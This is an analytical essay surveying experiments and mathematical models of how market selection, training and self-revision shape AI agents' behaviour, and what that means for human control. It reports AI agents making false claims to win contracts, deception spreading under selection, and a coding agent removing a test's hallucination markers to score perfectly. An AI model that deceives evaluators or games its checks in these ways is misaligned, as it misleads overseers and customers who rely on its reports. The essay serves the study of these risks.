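Nobody knows yet whether real buyers will abandon AI systems that cheat, but researchers can build small artificial markets and watch which agents survive. In October 2026, Charlie Pilgrim of the University of Leeds and three colleagues published the clearest of these experiments, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They found that charging agents for every word in such a market made them much worse at arithmetic, even though a wrong answer earned no more than a right one.

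### A market for arithmetic

Each run had twenty agents, all using Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that an agent receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so any working had to appear in the answer.

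Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents also paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, they paid no fine for errors but paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. The researchers then randomly picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent. The prompts therefore met Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

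Rewriting might have changed the prompts in a consistent direction regardless of which agents survived. To check this, the researchers added a neutral condition without money. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each of the three conditions ten times.

| Average over ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
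|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Both markets were harsh. An agent in the accuracy market had to get 80% of its answers right to break even, and one that got 37% right would typically go bankrupt within about five rounds. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, and the average agent was still losing money in the last round. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

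The surviving prompts are easy to interpret. They included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" in the token market, and "Double-check your calculations" in the accuracy market.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, which had no selection, from 38% to 67%. This rise is not statistically significant after correcting for the twelve tests the researchers ran, but it would have been if tested alone, so rewriting may well make prompts more careful. The fairest measure of selection's effect is therefore the gap between each market and the neutral condition in the last round. Accuracy was 27 points higher than neutral in the accuracy market and 57 points lower in the token market, and both gaps are significant. Rewriting alone could explain the longer answers in the accuracy market.

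Even the 27 points may be an underestimate. The neutral condition replaced two agents a round, while the accuracy market replaced fewer than one on average, so the neutral prompts had more chances to change through rewriting.

### Why cheap answers were wrong

Accuracy fell in the token market because agents that wrote less tended to be less accurate. Language models do long multiplication much better when they write out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and length was 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it is a property of the model rather than a result of selection.

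The agents could not have been strategising, because they never learned how the market paid them, received no feedback on their answers and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts did not know the payment rules either. The silent calculators only appeared far-sighted, as Alchian's lucky travellers did.

Here a trait that was bad for customers spread though no agent had a motive to harm them. This bears on the dispute over whether harmful traits need a selfish system to start them. Pilgrim and colleagues say the result resembles what Hendrycks calls selfish behaviour, which is fair given his broad definition. But they did not test whether agents would deceive people, seek power or resist replacement, all of which are very different from getting a sum wrong.

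The experiment also used only one model and one simple task, and the researchers adjusted some settings after a pilot. They chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and length were correlated. The experiment therefore shows that selection can act through a known correlation, but not how often unexpected correlations will cause problems.

The most unrealistic feature of the token market is that its customers never checked an answer. The researchers did not try charging for both words and errors, but their averages allow a rough estimate of how much checking would help. Suppose a careful agent uses 443 tokens and gets 6% of answers wrong, while a silent one uses 160 tokens and gets 90% wrong. If each error costs the agent *F* units, the average costs per answer are:

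careful agent = 443 + 0.06*F*

silent agent = 160 + 0.90*F*

The careful agent is cheaper to run when *F* is above about 337. If the fine were 500 for each error that customers caught, they would have to catch about two-thirds of the errors to make the careful agent cheaper. Most customers could do that when checking sums, which is easy. Checking a legal opinion or a long computer program is much harder.

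### Training and self-revision

Other experiments have also found AI behaviour getting worse under competition, but not always because of selection. Selection changes which systems are common, even if no individual system changes. Training changes the system itself by adjusting the model's internal numbers, and so does self-revision, in which an agent reviews its results and rewrites its own instructions. A developer can address these two causes by changing how it trains a model or stopping an agent from editing its instructions, but neither step changes which systems customers buy.

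In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions.

The trained models usually became more persuasive. When real people compared one trained model's sales pitches with the original model's, they preferred the trained model's 56% of the time. But harmful content also increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

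Some of the increases sound larger than they are. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, the most striking increase, but this was a rise from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while their win rate hardly improved, so deception was not always what won customers over. The experiment is evidence about training for approval rather than selection among models, because no population of models competed and multiplied. Such training could still make a model worse before it reaches a market.

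In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that revised their own instructions. Two agents competed for a contract, and another language model played the client and chose between them based on what they said. The researchers designed the bidders so that neither fully met the client's needs. In one example, the client needed a website in 14 days, but the cheaper developer needed 21. After a session of bidding, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once.

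The revision made agents much more successful. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. But the agents were already dishonest before they revised anything. Depending on the model, 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one false claim before the revision, and 90% to 98% did afterwards. The main change was that the agents won more often, and lying more may explain only part of that improvement.

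The experiment by Ying and colleagues had no population and no copying, so it cannot establish their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Rare alternatives cannot displace such a strategy once it is common in a population. They found that agents advised to be honest could still win. One model, Gemini, won every contract with this advice in a smaller set of ten scenarios, though agents given the advice still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Strategies built on deception did transfer better to new scenarios, which is more worrying than the rise in lying.

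### Selection for cooperation and selfishness

An older experiment found that competition can also favour generosity. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a game in which one agent gave away some of its resources and another received twice that amount. Agents could see how generous their partners had recently been. The experiment ran for ten generations. After each one, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

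The results depended on the model and on how generous its agents were at the start. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away at least half of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. With GPT-4o, average wealth declined in all five runs.

The cause is uncertain because the experiment mixed selection with deliberate planning. The agents knew that the best-performing half would survive, and they wrote their strategies accordingly. Vallinder and Hughes also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, so rewriting the strategies may have increased generosity regardless of who survived. Pilgrim and colleagues included their neutral condition to deal with this problem.

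Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested more directly whether selection spreads selfish instructions. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that had either a collective or a selfish attitude. After a series of games, each user compared results with another and was more likely to copy the other's model and attitude if the other had earned more. The assistants' strategies were fixed programs that language models had written beforehand.

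In the public goods game, players could keep a unit of money or contribute it to a fund, which the game doubled and divided equally. In the collective risk game, players could prevent a disaster only if enough of them contributed. In the shared resource game, players could ruin a resource by taking too much. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0%, the worst total result possible in the game, to 100%, the best.

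| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfishness did better in large groups partly because of the games' payoff rules. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues add that a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

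This is evidence that selection can spread selfish AI systems, but the researchers prompted the assistants to be selfish, and the assistants harmed other people's interests on behalf of their users. Such behavior could leave everyone worse off while humans remain in charge, so it does not yet amount to AI displacing humans.

### Farms that could feed people or grow

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) came closest to the larger claim by making agents choose between serving people and spreading. One hundred farms, each run by an AI agent, grew barley or hops and traded with each other to make beer. Each agent decided how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round 40 farms died, and farms that had invested more were more likely to take over the vacant places. Each farm had a short constitution, which new farms inherited. At first, the constitution required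 a farm to give humans at least half of its beer.

By the last twenty of the 100 rounds, humans were receiving about 6% of the beer. Farms that refused to trade with partners who did not share kept sharing for longer, but their sharing fell to a similar level. Chassang then tried more flexible farms, which applied their strictest trading rules only when sharing was common. With these farms, humans received 33% of the beer over the whole run, compared with 14% when farms had a simple rule to share, though humans' portion still declined over time.

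The agents' constitutions could also change without selection. The agents revised them after every round, and each farm had a one-in-four chance of having the model rewrite one of up to ten rules from scratch. If all ten places were equally likely to be chosen, a particular rule had a 2.5% chance of being rewritten each round and only about an 8% chance of lasting 100 rounds untouched. The experiment therefore needed a neutral condition. We can't infer from these odds how much sharing would have disappeared, because a rewritten rule could still require sharing.

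Selection probably helped preserve sharing. Rewriting was equally frequent in all versions, but sharing lasted longer where farms shunned partners who did not share. However, those farms also began with a second rule that mentioned giving beer to humans, which may have made the commitment harder to lose.

The game's rules also build in much of what Hendrycks wants to prove, because beer that a farm gave to humans could never help the farm grow. In real markets, AI systems mostly spread because people find them useful, so serving people is often how a system grows. The experiment is a better guide to a future economy in which AI systems no longer need human customers than to today's.

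### Measuring displacement

None of these experiments tested whether competition favours AI systems that displace people. A direct test could use customer-service agents that decide on refunds and differ in how often they refer difficult cases to a person. Buyers would choose agents for speed and low cost, with no reward or penalty for referrals. If referrals fell well below their level in a neutral condition, selection would have reduced people's role as a side effect, much as it removed accuracy from the token market. If buyers kept choosing agents that referred cases to people, that would count against Hendrycks's argument.

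Researchers would need to measure deception and power-seeking separately. They could give agents chances to hide a mistake or obstruct their own replacement, and record whether the agents took those chances more often after many rounds. The behaviour would have to be rare at the start, because if agents already lied in nine sessions out of ten, there would be little room for an increase.

Researchers would also have to find out whether more useful systems tend to be harder to control, because selection for usefulness would weaken human control only if they do. Comparing many versions of several models would show whether this link exists and how strong it is. The buyers should be real people spending their own money, because in all the experiments with selection, the researchers' rules determined which behavior was rewarded.

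Finally, the test would have to cover whole systems, including their prompts and memories, as Rana and Singh recommend for risk assessments. In the token market, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from getting 37% of their sums right in round 1 to 10% in round 25, even though the model itself stayed the same. A safety test of the model alone would have shown no change.

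## What do models predict when AI systems design their successors?

In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, a language model wrote the prompt of every replacement agent, so AI was already designing a small part of each successor. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design or improve their successors, including their code and training. This changes how selection works, because a system's long-run influence comes to depend on the successors it designs, and a flaw in those designs can spread even if no buyer or developer favours it. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe some of the consequences.

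### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price derived an equation that separates the effect of selection from the effect of differences between parents and offspring:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of *w* × (*z*′ − *z*)

- *z* is a system's value for some trait, such as the percentage of difficult cases that a customer-service agent refers to a person.
- *w* is the system's relative fitness, which is its number of successors divided by the average number.
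- *z*′ is the average value of the trait among its successors.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to have more successors, and negative if they tend to have fewer.

Suppose half of the agents in a market refer 40% of difficult cases to a person and half refer 20%, so the average is 30%. Buyers slightly prefer agents that refer less, so those agents have 1.1 successors each, against 0.9 for the others. The covariance is:

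(0.9 × 40 + 1.1 × 20)/2 − 30 = −1

If every successor is an exact copy, the second term is zero and the average falls to 29%. If the agents design their own successors, and each successor refers ten percentage points fewer cases than its parent, the second term is −10 and the average falls to 19%. If each successor instead referred ten points more, the average would rise to 39%, even though buyers prefer agents that refer fewer cases.

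In biology the second term is usually small. Harris (2026) points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that genetic mutations are small and random, while an advanced AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Biological results that assume rare mutation may therefore not hold for AI.

The best known of these results is Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. If there is no mutation, the second term disappears. Taking fitness itself, *f*, as the trait gives:

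change in average fitness = variance of *f* / average of *f*

Variance is never negative, so average fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types remain. In the example with exact copies, average fitness rises from 1 to 1.01 in one generation.

The theorem fails even in biology when mutation is frequent. Harris describes what biologists call survival of the flattest. A very fit organism may lose to a less fit one if most of its mutated offspring do badly, while the other's offspring are nearly as fit as their parent. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect. Long-run success depends on how well the descendants do, and an AI system that designs its own successors has far more influence over that than a virus does.

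### A branching tree of programs

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs. Each program has a certain probability of designing each of its possible successors. The tree has no loops because there are so many possible programs that designers would almost never return to an earlier one. The number of programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

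Harris assumes that people cannot control which successors a program proposes but can decide which of them to run. Fitness in the model is the amount of computing power that people allocate to a program's descendants. This is a breeder setting in which people select programs but no longer design them. The equations would be the same in an ecosystem setting, where nobody chose the fitness values.

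Fitness can fall in this model even if people always favour the better program. If each program designs only one successor, which is half as fit as its parent, people have nothing else to select and average fitness falls towards zero. Dog breeders rarely face this problem, because puppies resemble their parents and a litter offers some choice.

Harris measures a program's success by its lineage exponent, the factor by which its lineage grows per generation in the long run. The exponent is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of the program's descendants in each generation.

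For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 1.5, but all its descendants have a fitness of 0.9. Program B has a fitness of 1, but its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. The lineage exponents are 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B. After three generations the two lineages are almost the same size, and after twenty generations B's lineage is about thirty times as large as A's. A developer who compared only the fitness of A and B themselves would have wrongly picked A.

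A successor's lineage exponent can't exceed its parent's, because the parent's lineage includes the successor's. If all the exponents exist, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share. Selection therefore favours systems that design successful successors, and tests of present performance may not measure this ability at all.

### Keeping copies of what works

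Harris proves that average fitness rises to the highest level any program can reach if two conditions hold. First, fitness must have an upper limit, as it would if people allocated computing power by scores on a test with a maximum of 100. Second, every program must have at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. Harris calls this second condition η-locking.

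Locking preserves good designs. If a good program designs a series of bad successors, its locked copies still multiply at its full rate and eventually outnumber anything less fit. Even a very small η is enough, though progress may then be slow. The guarantee is much weaker if programs need only have a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as themselves. The long-run geometric mean of fitness then stays above η times the maximum, so with an η of 0.1 it could be as low as a tenth of the maximum.

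Without an upper limit on fitness, locking may not be enough. A new program could be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its lineage dominates the archive, even though most of its successors are useless. If this kept happening, a large share of the population could repeatedly be unfit.

High average fitness also does not make the population safe. If ten million copies are running and all but ten are as fit as possible, those ten might still be able to cause a catastrophe. Harris shows that convergence gives people a reliable level of benefit only if the harm a program can do is bounded, and people who fear an AI takeover doubt that it is.

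### When deception adds to fitness

The model's implication for alignment is clearest when people judge AI systems partly by impressions. Harris supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. He assumes that the two parts can occur in any combination and that successors inherit them independently. Under locking and bounded fitness, he proves that both rise to their maximum.

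Suppose, for example, that weak systems receive 6 units of computing power, capable ones receive 10, and deception adds 2 in either case. Every system makes exact copies of itself, and 97% of the population starts out weak and honest.

| Type of system | Fitness | Share at the start | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and honest | 6 | 97% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
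| Weak and deceptive | 8 | 1% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Capable and honest | 10 | 1% | 13% | 3% |
| Capable and deceptive | 12 | 1% | 79% | 97% |

Deception spreads here even though evaluators reward capability twice as much as deception. Capable, honest systems become more common at first because they replace weak ones, but they decline once their main competitors are both capable and deceptive.

Users in this example still get capable systems. The outcome could be worse if deception reduced capability, a possibility Harris rules out by assuming the two are independent. Suppose the best honest design earned 10 units from capability, while the best deceptive one earned 7 from capability and 4 from deception. The deceptive design would win 11 to 10, and people would end up with systems that were both dishonest and less capable.

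Cowen asked for a formal model, and Harris's model provides part of what he wanted, though it has no contracts. Harris assumes that deception earns a system more copies, so his model cannot show how often this happens in practice.

### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of human judgement. In the example, this would remove the 2 units that deception earns. Capable systems would still take over the population, but the honest and deceptive ones would be equally fit, and each would make up about half of the population after twenty generations.

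Objective criteria could also reward something people don't want. Harris acknowledges that systems could still get a high score without doing what the test is supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, for example, used an entirely objective criterion and still favoured agents that got their sums wrong.

The proposal also relies on a sharp difference between deceiving a person and gaming a program, but this difference can be small. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, report that a coding agent bred by the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use, in which an agent claims to have used a tool that it never ran. The agent got this score by removing the markers that the test used to detect hallucinations. No human judge was involved, but anyone who later read the score would have been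 misled.

Objective tests are most promising for tasks where the score closely matches what people want. For example, a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid, so a system has little to gain from sounding convincing. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a system would give good medical advice or accept being shut down. Developers could add human reviewers who can reject a system but not award it extra computing power, but a system would still benefit from deceiving them whenever that prevented a rejection. Any human check that affects copying brings back some of the pressure to deceive that Harris wants to remove, but without any such checks, people could not stop a system that scored well and behaved badly.

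### Three speeds of evolution

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ask how quickly a population adapts to a changed environment. In each generation of their model, one of two actions succeeds, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest when 60% of its members choose it, since some members then survive whichever action succeeds. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth a lineage loses by behaving differently with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of error that Blume and Easley use for investors.

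They then suppose that the probability changes permanently from 40% to 60%. A few individuals already behave in the new optimal way, while the rest still follow the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which the population could adapt:

- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed, so the population adapts only as the lineage with the right behaviour outgrows the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the other lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the optimum, and passes on the improvement.
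- In agent-directed evolution, this lineage also creates *n* variants of itself in each generation. An evaluator picks the best, which then learns as before.

In the main numerical example, one individual in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour, and learning closes 10% of the gap per generation. Each generation, the agents create one variant that closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

| Type of evolution | Long-run rate at which lost growth shrinks | Value in the example | Generations to eliminate 99% of the loss |
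|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2*G* | 0.82 | 6.2 |

Here Δ is the initial growth advantage of the right behaviour, about 0.08 per generation, and *G* is the average gain from search.

Agent-directed evolution always has a higher long-run rate than Lamarckian evolution, because it adds search to the same learning. But Lamarckian evolution beats Darwinian evolution in the long run only if learning is effective enough:

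λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the example, λ must exceed about 7.8%. When Lo and Zhao reduced it to 1%, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations, longer than natural selection alone.

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the right behaviour is very rare at the start. Making it ten times rarer would add about 28 generations. If no individual started with it, selection could never produce it, because the model has no mutation. Learning and search do not have to wait for the few individuals with the right behaviour to multiply.

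Creating more variants per generation shortens the time, but with diminishing returns. Five variants reduce it from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and ten reduce it to 3.9. If variants required no resources, an agent optimizing only for speed would create as many as it could. Lo and Zhao compare this to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, when about 10,000 AI agents searched in parallel for 88 hours before finding a solution. If each variant uses resources, the best number is limited, and it is smaller for harder problems because each attempt achieves less.

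### Moving quickly towards the wrong target

All this assumes that the evaluator knows what good behaviour is. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agents then approach that target as fast as they would the right one, and creating more variants gets them there sooner. Their scores keep improving, so anyone who sees only the scores would think the process was working.

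Natural selection can eventually correct the error in this model, because a lineage with the right behaviour still grows faster, but it corrects small errors more slowly. Suppose the right behaviour is to choose the first action 60% of the time, and again only one individual in 10,000 does so. With a target of 30%, the right behaviour would typically take about 50 generations to spread to half the population. With a target of 50% it would take about 450, and with a target of 55% about 1,800. Agents that create one variant per generation would cover most of the distance to any of these targets in about six generations.

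A small error does less harm in each generation than a large one, but it can last much longer. Correction also depends on feedback that does not share the evaluator's mistake. In the model, individuals that choose the wrong action leave no offspring, whatever their scores. AI developers often use the same kind of test to train models and to decide which ones to release. If both relied on the same flawed test, a lineage with the right behaviour would have no advantage, and the error might never disappear.

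### What the models leave out

The two models do not include firms, prices or laws, so they can show what follows from a given set of rewards, but not which traits people will reward. They also do not include people as competitors, so they cannot show that AI will displace people. Lo and Zhao model humans and AI systems together in a separate paper.

Harris leaves out communication and cooperation between AI systems, and his programs cannot change how they design successors in response to what people do. The model may therefore overestimate human control, since a system that could tell how people allocate computing power might design successors to exploit that allocation. The branches of his tree also cannot merge, so lineages cannot borrow from each other. Borrowing could rescue a lineage with poor designs, but it could also spread a harmful trait well beyond the lineage where it arose.

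Lo and Zhao's agents choose how much to search, but they never get better at learning or searching. Many forecasters consider recursive self-improvement so important because better systems become better at making improvements, and the model omits this feedback. Including it could make adaptation much faster, towards either the right target or the wrong one. Every variant in the model also moves towards the evaluator's target, whereas many real changes to software make it worse.

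Both models use generations as their unit of time, and a generation might last an afternoon for a prompt or months for a large language model. Turning their results into dates would require evidence about how fast AI development moves and how much of that work AI does.

### AI's present share of the work

Some of this evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3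 times.

The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders who see only released models may underestimate the change.

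The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This claim is broader than the evidence supports, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the findings may not apply to more complex work.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

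Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment. Progress comes partly from using more computing power to train models and partly from better methods, so doubling it through methods alone would require methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power does not change, researchers' work must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the present speed-up in researchers' work may be about ten times, since the easiest improvements are found first, but her calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Anthropic's staff informally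 put the figure at about twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions one of them. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. In one model that Karthik Tadepalli uses, progress in methods is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

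Doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration, but computing power for experiments is a separate input.

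METR's estimate measures how fast AI is improving, not who decides what the next model should be like. AI could do most of the programming while people still chose the goals, or it could do less of the programming but make more of the important design choices. Only the second case would bring Anthropic closer to Harris's model, in which people have stopped designing AI systems and only decide which ones to run. If Tadepalli is right, that remaining decision still matters a great deal, because people could slow the process by giving experiments less computing power, however much of the design work AI did.

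## Would machines that depend on people keep serving them?

In his 1863 letter to The Press, Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, much as humans need their livestock. But he thought this complete dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. He was less confident nine years later in *Erewhon*, where he found only "reason to hope" for kindness and expected the machines to rule people with a rod of iron.

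The comparison with livestock is less comforting than he made it sound, because a farmer who depends on sheep has to keep a flock but can still send any one of them to slaughter.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) turned Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model. They found that dependence on people makes helpful machines spread only if people give their support mainly to the machines that helped them.

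### A benefit that every lineage shares

The model's basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. Each instance earns resources, such as revenue, that are used to create more instances. A self-directed instance uses all its resources to multiply, while an aligned instance devotes a fraction *c* of them to a service to humans, such as public health. "Aligned" here means benefiting people rather than obeying them, so an advertising system that did exactly what its owner wanted could still be self-directed.

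Suppose two lineages double in every cycle of training and deployment, until one starts spending 10% of its resources on public health and its growth factor falls to 1.8. The healthier population builds more data centres, which raises both growth factors by 20%, to 2.16 for the helpful lineage and 2.4 for its rival. The helpful lineage now grows faster than it did before, but its growth factor is still 10% lower than its rival's. After twenty cycles, its size relative to the rival has fallen by 88%.

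A lineage that makes humanity richer or healthier therefore gains no competitive advantage, even if every lineage needs humanity. The altruists in the earlier calculation gained no advantage either.

### Helping people as insurance

Copies of one AI system can fail together because they share weights, data centres and suppliers. For example, a single fault in shared infrastructure could have stopped all the agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem. After such a failure, somebody has to repair the system or replace its hardware before the lineage can grow again.

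If people first restore the instances that helped them, earlier help works like an insurance policy. The lineage pays a premium in normal cycles, through slower growth, and collects after a failure. A lineage can also insure itself partially, with some instances helping people while the others multiply. Without rewards in normal cycles, its long-run growth rate is:

growth rate = *p* log[(1 − *s*)*H* + *A* + *f*(2*s* − 1)*H*] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *cf*)]

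- *f* is the aligned share, the proportion of instances that help people.
- *p* is the probability of a shared failure in each cycle.
- *s* is the accuracy of human targeting. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so an *s* of one half means that they choose at random.
- *A* is the number of successors an instance leaves after a failure without human help, and *H* is the number it leaves in addition if people restore it.
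- *m* is the number of successors a self-directed instance leaves in a normal cycle.

The first term covers failures and the second covers normal cycles. The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds, so a lineage that one failure wipes out cannot recover, however fast it grew before.

Suppose a failure occurs in one cycle out of twenty, helping carries a 10% penalty, people never misjudge an instance, and AI systems cannot restore themselves. Self-directed instances double in normal cycles, and each restored instance leaves one successor. The table shows how lineages that start with one unit of computing power change over nineteen normal cycles and one failure.

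| Aligned share | Growth factor in a normal cycle | Growth factor in a failure | Size after 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.1 | 43,000 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.5 | 99,000 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1 | 71,000 |

The optimal aligned share under these conditions is *p*/*c*, or 50%. Lo and Zhao also simulated six types of lineage over 200 cycles with random failures. The wholly self-directed type disappeared at the first failure. Runs of failures favoured the more helpful types, and long periods without them favoured the less helpful ones. The half-aligned type eventually became the most common, without any instance having to foresee a failure or care about people.

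People can also reward helpful instances in normal cycles, for example with hardware or capital. If the reward is a fraction *B* of what an instance normally produces, full alignment wins whenever:

(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*

This resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human targeting in place of relatedness, so well-targeted rewards could substitute for the kinship that humans and AI systems lack. If the cost is 10%, the reward must be at least 12.5% when people judge with 90% accuracy, and at least 50% when they judge with 60% accuracy.

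### How accurate must people be, and how dependent the machines?

Without such rewards, alignment lasts only if people judge accurately enough and AI systems remain bad enough at restoring themselves. Both limits depend on how often failures happen. This table again uses a 10% penalty for helping.

| | One failure in 20 cycles | One failure in 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned share under ideal conditions | 50% | 20% |
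| Accuracy people must exceed, if AI cannot restore itself | 74% | 86% |
| Self-restoration, relative to human restoration, at which alignment disappears, if people never err | 53% | 20% |

AI systems that fail less often have less need for people to restore them, so selection favours giving people less help. If the systems fail once in fifty cycles, alignment disappears once they are a fifth as good at restoring themselves as people are.

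Smaller shortfalls also add up. With one failure in twenty cycles, 90% accuracy alone reduces the aligned share from 50% to 38%. If AI systems are also a fifth as good as people at restoration, the share falls to 14%.

### How the arrangement can erode

A lineage can maintain itself instead of earning human help, for example by putting some of its resources into backup data centres or robots that replace broken hardware. In the model, selection switches abruptly from favouring help for people to favouring self-repair once a unit of resources restores more instances through self-repair than through helping people. The lineage still spends resources to protect itself against losses, but none of them go to people. If people target their help better, the switch happens later, but they cannot prevent it this way if repair technology keeps improving.

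Growth in the number of AI instances can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people's help is initially ten times as effective as self-repair for each instance, with one failure in twenty cycles and perfect targeting. The aligned share is then about 40%. If the total amount of human help stays fixed while the AI population grows, each instance gets less, and alignment disappears when the population is a little over five times its original size. The loss is permanent if AI systems can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, failures may shrink the population enough for alignment to return. This problem applies to help such as replacement chips, but not to software patches, because one patch can restore any number of copies.

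People may also leave the work of judging AI systems to others. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people judge carefully while others restore instances at random. If both groups benefit equally from aligned AI, the careful people carry the extra burden of judging and leave fewer descendants, until almost nobody judges. In the example with one failure in twenty cycles, about 49% of people must judge perfectly for any alignment to survive. Careful judges can persist if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only once there are enough of them.

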